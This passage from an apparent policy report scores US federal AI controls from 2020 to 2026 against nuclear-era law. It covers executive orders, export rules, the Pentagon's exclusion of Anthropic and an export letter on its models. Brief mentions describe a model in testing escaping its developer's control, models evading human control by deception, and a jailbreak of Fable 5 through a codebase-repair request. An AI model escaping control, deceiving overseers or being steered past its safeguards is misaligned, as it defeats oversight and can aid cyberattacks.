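Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the bomb and AI projects "polar opposites", because the US government started and oversaw the work on the bomb and understood the science. A Foreign Affairs essay, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, makes a similar point. Governments designed and built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies with strong commercial incentives build most AI and develop it faster than governments can regulate it. On this view, scoring AI policy against the 1946 Act penalizes a government for not owning something it never made.

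The objection is right about the history. Taking title to fissionable material in 1946 cost the government little, but taking title to model weights would require it to pay private investors enormous compensation. A severity score of 4 therefore represents a much bigger intervention in AI than it did in nuclear policy, and a low score on material or production does not show that officials were careless.

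It does not invalidate the measurement, however. The indicators record who owns the technology, among other things, and the private origin of frontier AI helps explain the result. The benchmark also includes periods when private bodies had a large role. Foundations and universities supported most American fission research in early 1940, and companies owned power reactors after 1954. Readers who think the monopoly of 1946 is an unfair comparison can use the later columns instead. Those columns still describe an industry that the government built before letting companies in, so no period of nuclear history matches a technology that began in private hands and stayed there.

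The government's lack of AI expertise is harder to account for in the scores. The commission inherited people who knew how to make plutonium, but an AI agency would have to recruit from the companies it regulated. Two agencies with the same legal powers would get the same institution score even if only one had staff who understood the technology.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy. She examines three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the language of a new Manhattan Project. But she thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person.

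An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might later help others cause great harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the 25th Amendment provides a way to remove him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer to investors and shareholders. Gibbons concludes that the scale of the possible damage justifies institutional limits on their decisions.

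The permission indicator covers only part of this concern. It records whether a developer needs official approval to release a model, but not who inside the company makes the decision or whether anyone there can overrule them. If a company gave its board a veto over releases, no score would change.

The gap is larger on safety. The Defense Department calls keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control" "surety". AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. Gibbons thinks surety is much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons, and she cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to show that even a model still in testing can escape its developer's control. She argues that advanced models should have the same level of surety as nuclear weapons if they are as dangerous as some experts claim.

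The scale measures how strict the rules are, not whether they work. A breach on its own would change none of the scores, even if every safeguard had failed. The nuclear scores have the same limitation. Klaus Fuchs, for example, passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside a programme with security clearances, compartmentalised information and censored mail. Judging how safe AI is requires other evidence, such as test results and incident reports.

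The point about surety is also a reason to question leaving weapons out. If a frontier model is more like a warhead than a reactor, the fairest nuclear comparison is a permanent state monopoly, which would score 4 throughout, and the loosening after 1954 would be irrelevant to AI. The civilian comparison seems better for models that companies sell to the public for ordinary work, but a model with powerful offensive abilities that its developer withholds from sale would be more like a weapon. The scores can't be used to decide which comparison fits a particular model.

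*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, in AI Frontiers, objects that nuclear weapons have binary strategic value, because even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI increases by degrees. This difference weakens any claim that a single control could keep a rival from gaining an advantage. It matters less for the indicators, which measure what Washington required of developers and do not depend on how the technology affects the balance of power. But it makes the permission indicator harder to apply, because a licensing rule needs a threshold and there is no sharp change in danger to mark where lawmakers should put it.

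The Foreign Affairs essay adds that the comparison gives nuclear control too much credit, because people still dispute its successes. It also notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. That would help explain low scores for AI, but it is no reason not to calculate them. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees a similar danger in historical comparisons generally, which is that people facing uncertainty look for a past event and end up with a story with a reassuring ending. In the nuclear case, the story is that the superpowers managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War.

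A high score should not be reassuring, because American nuclear policy still scored 1.00 in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

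## 2020 to 2025: scoring reporting rules, contracts and voluntary commitments

As far as public records show, the federal government did not own or license any frontier model between 2020 and 2025, or make any company's training methods secret. It paid for research, restricted chip exports, collected promises from developers and, for just under a year, required them to send reports. Presidents and departments did most of this by order, so their successors could quickly undo it. Donald Trump revoked the main order on the day he returned to office.

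### 2020 to 2022: research money and chip licences

In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export one kind of AI software to any country except Canada. The software automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The rule scores 0 because this is a specialised tool, not a general-purpose model.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the federal code. It expanded research funding and set up a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI. Universities that took the money could generally publish their results, whereas Columbia's uranium contract of November 1940 put its physicists under government secrecy rules. The new office had no particular responsibility for frontier models, so it also scores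 0. Counting it, as the nuclear scores count the Uranium Committee of 1939, would add 0.03 to the total for 2021 and change the next two years' peak totals little or not at all.

In August 2022 Congress provided about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. Chipmakers that took the money agreed not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. This condition did not bind any of the five developers in the base.

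The first control to score is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. The part on chips took effect two weeks later. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they supplied no American goods. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had similarly barred private citizens from helping to produce fissionable material abroad.

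The rule scores 2 for foreign exchange because officials could refuse a licence. It applied to everyone in the country, so by the scoring rules it bound all five developers, although chipmakers such as Nvidia lost far more business. The bureau had already written to Nvidia in August to require licences for its best chips, but that letter bound only Nvidia, which is outside the base of five developers.

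The rule had two large gaps. It covered shipments of hardware but not remote use, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. It also didn't cover model weights, which American developers could send to most countries without permission.

### 2023: promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced that month, did not take part. Eight more companies joined in September, but none of them is in the base of five.

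The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased weights by limiting access to employees who needed it for their jobs and by watching for insider threats. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, which the companies intended to keep until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

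These commitments score 1 on three indicators:

- material, for the protection of weights;
- people, for the limits on staff access;
- permission, for the tests before release.

The voluntary commitments of 2023 were weaker in one respect than the physicists' arrangement of 1940, which had an outside committee to review doubtful papers. Each AI company ran or commissioned its own tests and decided for itself whether the results were good enough.

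On 1 November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its staff would test models and write guidance, but could not demand access to a model or stop its release. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former adviser on AI, described the institute as "purely voluntary" in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Buchanan said xAI had an agreement too. The institute scores 1, as the Uranium Committee did.

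### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

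Unlike the 1946 definition of Restricted Data, the definition in Biden's executive order covered only finished models with dangerous abilities, not research papers or training methods. The order also called for bringing foreign AI experts to the United States "not just to study, but to stay", and for working on safety with other nations, including competitors, whereas in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain.

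Officials could not easily measure a model's dangers before anyone had trained it, so section 4.2 relied on numbers until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. A company had to report to the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The reports had to cover:

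- training activities and the security measures around them;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of safety tests.

Biden also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power, even if nobody had used it for a training run above the reporting threshold. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach that threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little under twelve days.

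The order relied on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on industrial supplies, which also lets a president collect information from industry. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. The department started with a pilot survey. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, which it never finished. It said at the time that it knew of no more than fifteen companies above the thresholds.

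Accounts of this duty differ. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* calls the order a series of voluntary commitments that included "asking" companies to share test results. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government. Most of its sections did give instructions to agencies, but Section 4.2 was compulsory, and Buchanan said that companies had to share their results. He called this the closest the administration came to regulation. He said it really affected only the top few laboratories, which had not known it was coming and were not all pleased. Some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of an employee's work.

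The duty scores 1 because it is a reporting rule. From 28 January 2024 it counts under material (for reports on weights), production (clusters) and permission (training plans and tests). All five developers are counted as bound for the whole period, which is generous because a survey of a few companies fell well short of the permanent system the department proposed.

### Open weights and the October 2024 memorandum

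The order also asked the Commerce Department to study models whose developers publish the weights. In July 2024 the department concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. Buchanan defended that conclusion. He thought open models greatly helped innovation, although users could easily remove their safeguards. Also in July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the reporting threshold.

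On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI with instructions for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. It made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. It told the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, to run classified tests of whether models could help people make nuclear or radiological weapons. It also told intelligence agencies to focus more on foreign spying on American AI companies and to pass warnings to those companies.

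None of these instructions required anything of a developer, so the memorandum scores 0. Buchanan said it was meant to signal that the government wanted to help laboratories with security, but that it came too late in Biden's term for officials to build on it. Besides hacking, he worried that laboratory staff talked too freely, and said anyone at the right San Francisco house party could hear them discussing the techniques they used. A Los Alamos physicist who did that in 1944 would have broken rules he had agreed to in writing. An AI researcher who did it in 2024 might have broken a contract with an employer, but no secrecy law applied unless the work was for the government.

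### January 2025: a rule on model weights that nobody had to obey

The Biden administration came closest to treating model weights as a controlled material in its last week in office, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in the world. It also controlled, for the first time, the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

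In practice this meant closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries could largely avoid the licence requirement, and officials would normally refuse applications to send weights elsewhere. Open models were exempt, so a company could have ended the bureau's control over a model's weights by publishing them.

As written, this rule deserves a 3 for foreign exchange, because it was a general ban with exceptions for approved countries. It resembled the 1951 amendment on sharing nuclear information. But no one ever had to comply with it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but compliance was not due until 15 May (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), and companies had a year to meet some of the requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

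On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the department told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, promised a formal notice of withdrawal and said a replacement would follow. The rule scores 0 because nobody ever had to comply with it. The earlier chip licences stayed in force, so foreign exchange remains at 2 for the year.

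A separate Treasury rule had taken effect on 2 January. It barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that developed AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or AI for several military uses. This was another restriction on helping a rival produce the technology, but it does not raise the score because it covered only one country's industry.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order directing his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting duty had lasted 358 days. Congress had never voted on it, so Trump could end it with an order of his own. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, stood for eight years before Congress rewrote it.

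The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on security and competition with China. Testing remained voluntary. The White House did not formally release the companies from their 2023 promises, and Anthropic said it still stood by them.

### Pentagon contracts and clearances

In January 2025, Biden's departing national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI differed from atomic weapons, space and the internet because it was being developed outside government and without security clearances. He thought the government and the companies would need a new kind of relationship, but said he did not yet know whether it would rest on regulation and support or on something more ambitious.

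The Trump administration built that relationship mainly by becoming a customer. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The company said the work would include nuclear security, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would help review how the laboratories used the model. These clearances raise OpenAI's people score from 1 to 2, the level for checks on staff of particular secret projects.

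In June the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". The department committed just under $2 million at the start, and the work was due to be completed in July 2026. Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta, received contracts with the same ceiling on 14 July. The four contracts were worth at most $800 million in total, compared with more than $100 billion of private investment in AI the year before.

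The Pentagon's contracts are harder to score than Columbia's 1940 contract, which scores 2 for both information and people. The companies already owned the models and kept selling them to the public. Some of the military work was probably secret, and anyone who handled classified material would have needed a clearance under the ordinary rules for defence contractors. But there is nothing in the public award notices about clearances or restrictions on the companies' training methods. The main scores therefore exclude these contracts.

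### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which he compared with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department was to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its seventeen national laboratories, use them to train AI models for science, and use AI agents to test ideas and automate research. The energy secretary had to show the system working on at least one problem within 270 days. The order also called for strict vetting of outside users and protection of classified and sensitive data. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

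Several of these laboratories descend directly from the Manhattan Project, and private contractors still run most of them for the government. The Genesis Mission therefore copied the way the Atomic Energy Commission organised research, and gave scientists access to government computers. It did not copy the commission's monopoly, so companies kept their own data centres, weights and customers. None of the five developers lost any legal right or needed any new permission, so the mission scores 0.

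The same is true of the department's plan for private AI data centres on federal land. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer sites for them, and in July Trump replaced that order with his own. The department chose Oak Ridge, the Idaho National Laboratory, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky, where one of the commission's uranium enrichment plants had stood. The companies would own what they built there. A state-owned data centre that a company ran under contract would have scored higher, but no developer had to use one.

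### Nuclear-style proposals that never became law

The following proposals score 0, but they show which parts of nuclear history American officials thought worth copying.

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. This was close to the licensing of private reactors after 1954. The proposal was an outline and did not lead to a law.

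The Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, would have used the national laboratories and authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for computing power, scientific models and research on AI risks. Like the later Genesis Mission, it would have expanded public research alongside a private industry. Congress did not pass it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation to Congress. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked the defence secretary to give AI the highest priority rating for industrial supplies, so that suppliers would serve AI projects before other customers. The funding and priority resemble those of the Army's 1942 programme. The commission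 did not recommend state ownership of models or secrecy about research, the features that made the original project unusual.

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the closest of these proposals to the nuclear model. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and to hand over code, training data or weights if the department asked. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would also have had to give Congress options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation.

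The two senators chose the department that inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories and its control of Restricted Data. Their bill was still much milder than the act of 1946. It would have required developers to submit to tests, but it set no standard that a model had to pass. Congress had not passed it by the end of the year.

### Did an official threaten to classify AI mathematics?

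The best-known claim that Washington was considering nuclear-style secrecy for AI comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm. In July 2024 they explained on their podcast why they were endorsing Trump. Fortune (2024) reported their account of a meeting with Biden's officials, which they dated to that May. They said they had argued that regulating AI technology, as opposed to its uses, could mean banning some kinds of mathematics. Andreessen said the officials replied, "verbatim", that the government had classified entire areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that it could do the same for "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

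In February 2026 Horowitz gave AWG his own version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He said he had raised the point about mathematics himself, and that an unnamed official answered, "Yes, we can do that." The official added that the government had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the material was still classified. Both men describe an official who cited nuclear secrecy as a precedent, but Horowitz's version is much weaker, because the official confirms that the government has the power to shut down research, whereas in Andreessen's he threatens to use it.

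Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the two investors saying they met Jake Sullivan and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, among others. Neither investor attributes the remark to either man in these accounts.

The public replies were mostly about a different complaint. In December 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials wanted to let only a couple of companies survive, under government control, and had told him not to fund AI start-ups. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew how the other people in the room remembered it. When Weiss then asked Sam Altman about the plan, he said "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies, and nobody had proposed anything like it. Altman was not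 asked about classified mathematics, so his denial does not settle whether an official made that remark.

Sullivan told Axios that his conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. He recalled Andreessen arguing that a national security adviser should want the world's AI applications to run on American technology, which Sullivan thought was a fair point. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that they had talked about start-ups and competition. He defended the administration's record on competition, and Klein did not ask him about secrecy. None of these men confirmed or denied the remark about physics.

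Everyone involved had an interest in the argument. Andreessen's firm had invested in several AI companies, and he had published a manifesto against AI regulation in 2023. Weiss's outlet, The Free Press, disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that Andreessen and his wife had been small early investors in the outlet. Altman ran one of the companies that such a plan would have protected, and Sullivan and Buchanan were defending their own work. An official likely said something about nuclear secrecy, since two people who were present tell roughly the same story. Their accounts are much weaker evidence for the exact words, or for any plan.

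The government would have needed Congress to carry out the threat legally, because the ordinary classification rules do not cover mathematics that a company pays for, and the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects. The history, at least as Andreessen told it, was also wrong. Officials had released all the basic atomic science by 1953, and physics research did not vanish.

### The scores for 2020 to 2025

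The table gives each year's peak score, with the sustained score in brackets. In 2023, for example, promises by four of the five developers to protect their weights were in place for 164 days, so the sustained score for material is 1 × 0.8 × 164 ÷ 365 = 0.36.

| Indicator | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Material | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.36) | 1 (0.99) | 1 (0.81) |
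| Production | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.93) | 1 (0.05) |
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.36) | 1 (0.80) | 2 (0.98) |
| Permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.36) | 1 (0.99) | 1 (0.81) |
| Foreign exchange | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.39) | 2 (2.00) | 2 (2.00) | 2 (2.00) |
| Institution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.17) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) |
| Patents and penalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **0** | **0.06 (0.01)** | **0.19 (0.10)** | **0.22 (0.21)** | **0.25 (0.18)** |

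The peak total rose in 2025 because one company's staff worked on secret projects with clearances. The sustained total fell because Trump ended a requirement that had applied to all five companies. The scores for patents and penalties stay at 0 throughout. People who break export rules can go to prison, and officials can order inventors to keep a patent application secret, but these laws cover many technologies and have no special provisions for AI.

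Some of the 2025 entries depend on judgement. If the 2023 promises lapsed when Biden left office, the sustained total for the year falls from 0.18 to 0.11. If the January rule on weights counts from its effective date until its withdrawal, the peak total is 0.28 and the sustained total 0.19. Treating the Pentagon's contracts like Columbia's would give a peak of 0.31 and a sustained total of 0.21. The last two changes together would bring the peak to only 0.34, about half the total for the 1964 nuclear law.

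| Indicator | Reason for each non-zero score |
|---|---|
| Material | 2023: four developers promised to protect their weights. 2024: from 28 January, all five had to report who held their weights and how they protected them. 2025: the reporting duty ended on 20 January, and the four promises remained. |
| Production | 2024: owners of large computing clusters had to report them from 28 January. 2025: the same duty, for the first 20 days of the year. |
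| People | 2023 and 2024: four developers promised to limit staff access to weights. 2025: the promises remained, and from 30 January OpenAI staff with clearances worked with the nuclear weapons laboratories. |
| Permission | 2023: four developers promised to test models before release. 2024: all five had to report training plans and test results from 28 January. 2025: the reporting duty ended on 20 January, and the four promises remained. |
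| Foreign exchange | 2022: exports of advanced AI chips to China needed a licence from 21 October. 2023 to 2025: the licence requirement stayed in force all year. |
| Institution | 2023: the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November. 2024 and 2025: the institute, under its new name from June 2025, tested models by agreement with their developers. |

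## 2026: scoring pre-release review, an export order and new proposals

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to two of its models. The order lasted 18 days, and no stricter federal control on a frontier model is on the public record. Ten days before it was issued, President Trump had signed an order stating that it did not create compulsory licences for new models. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over contract terms, six companies signed a voluntary accord, and members of Congress proposed bills that did not become law.

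### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on his terms.

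These two threats were hard to reconcile, because the Defense Production Act is for goods the military needs urgently and a supply-chain designation is for goods it cannot safely use. It was also doubtful that the Act covered this dispute, which was about conditions of use, since Congress wrote it to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. The closest nuclear equivalent is the Atomic Energy Commission's emergency power, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, to order a private reactor to operate.

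Hegseth chose the designation, and on 3 March he barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged the bans in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
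|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Position in mid-November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic; the company has challenged the ruling |

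The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's designation of the company "unlawful retaliation" for its public statements on AI policy (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

The appeals court majority concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges accepted that the department had skipped procedures it owed the company before the exclusion, but treated this as a harmless error.

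To justify the exclusion, the government pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe notes that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the other one, required malicious intent.

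The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could be a supply-chain risk, since every developer trains its own models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in its refusals and its dispute over terms.

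The effect on contractors was limited. They had to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer told them to in writing, although the department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving the company. Anthropic's other customers could keep using Claude.

The designation scores 0. It changed Anthropic's legal position, but it was a purchasing decision and did not restrict the company's weights, data centres, staff or releases. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also scores 0, because threats never count.

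The dispute could hardly have happened under the nuclear model. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford for the government, so it had no product of its own to attach conditions to. The commission could have replaced it and kept the plant. In 2026 the Pentagon could drop Anthropic, but it would lose Claude too.

The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer is a closer parallel. He lost his clearance although the review board found him loyal. The appeals court in Washington likewise held that officials could exclude a supplier as a risk without showing that it meant any harm.

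### Executive Order 14409: early access by agreement

On 2 June Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which the Federal Register published three days later as Executive Order 14409. Most of it concerned the government's own defences against cyberattacks. Agencies had to prioritise protecting their networks, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could find and repair software flaws together. Section 3 dealt with new models.

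It gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would decide which models had reached it after consulting the White House and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers, which would work like this:

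1. A company that is developing a powerful model asks the government whether it is covered.
2. The NSA director decides, using the classified tests.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. Officials must protect its confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

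The company could decline at every step. The order added that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump had shelved an earlier draft in May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Before the draft appeared, some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the draft and the signed order ruled this out.

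Joe Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold in computing operations. The 2026 order relies on a model's measured ability, so it can include improvements that developers make after the main training run. But a company cannot calculate whether its model meets the threshold, because the tests are secret. The tests also measure only cyberattack skills, a narrower set of dangers than Biden's definition covered.

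Choosing the NSA also departed from the civilian control that Congress preferred in 1946, since it left the head of a Defense Department agency to judge which models were dangerous. He had far less power than the Atomic Energy Commission, though, because his decision imposed no duty on anyone.

The arrangement scores 1 for permission. The secret tests do not raise the information score, because officials could already classify the government's own work and developers kept control of their training methods.

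### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in June. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a limited group.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

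The letter explicitly included deemed exports, so a British engineer without a green card at Anthropic's San Francisco office could not use the model her own team had built. Permanent residents could still use it, because export rules do not count them as foreign persons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this an "is informed" letter and sent one to Nvidia in 2022. The bureau uses these letters to require one company to get a licence for particular goods, without a public rule or a comment period. An ordinary federal rule takes months, but Anthropic had to comply with Lutnick's letter the evening it arrived.

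Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal grounds. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers goods that could help an adversary's military intelligence. The letter went much further than the purpose of section 744.22, since it treated a Canadian schoolteacher the same as a Chinese intelligence officer.

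The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it had to do this to be sure of complying. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The last reply came just before 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, a little over four and a half hours after the letter.

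Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains why the rule's nationality restriction was so hard to enforce. The rule covered people who log in to a chatbot and also other companies' software that sends requests to the model automatically, and a foreign employee of any of those companies might be using that software. The law firm believes this was the first time the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

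The same rule would have been routine at Los Alamos, because the Atomic Energy Commission had a file on everyone who saw Restricted Data. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it did not know their nationalities, so the rule took the product off the market.

### Was using the model an export?

People abroad who use a hosted model send questions to a data centre and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights. A Harvard Law Review essay says it is unsettled whether sending those answers counts as an export. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, the government sees access to an AI capability as similar to access to controlled technical knowledge. On that view, an export can occur even when the computer and the user are both in California.

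Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes controlling both a model and access to it as unprecedented. The October 2022 chip rule did not cover remote use. The abandoned January 2025 rule made allowances for allies, but Lutnick's letter exempted no country.

No court examined any of this. The government had to persuade a judge first in the *Progressive* case, but in 2026 the department needed only a letter. The letter's text became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Anthropic objected but complied, and the department withdrew the order before anyone could test it in court.

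### What each side said about the danger

The government explained very little in public. Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, and his department declined to comment to Bloomberg. S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

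Most of what outsiders know about the reason comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The government had given only spoken evidence.

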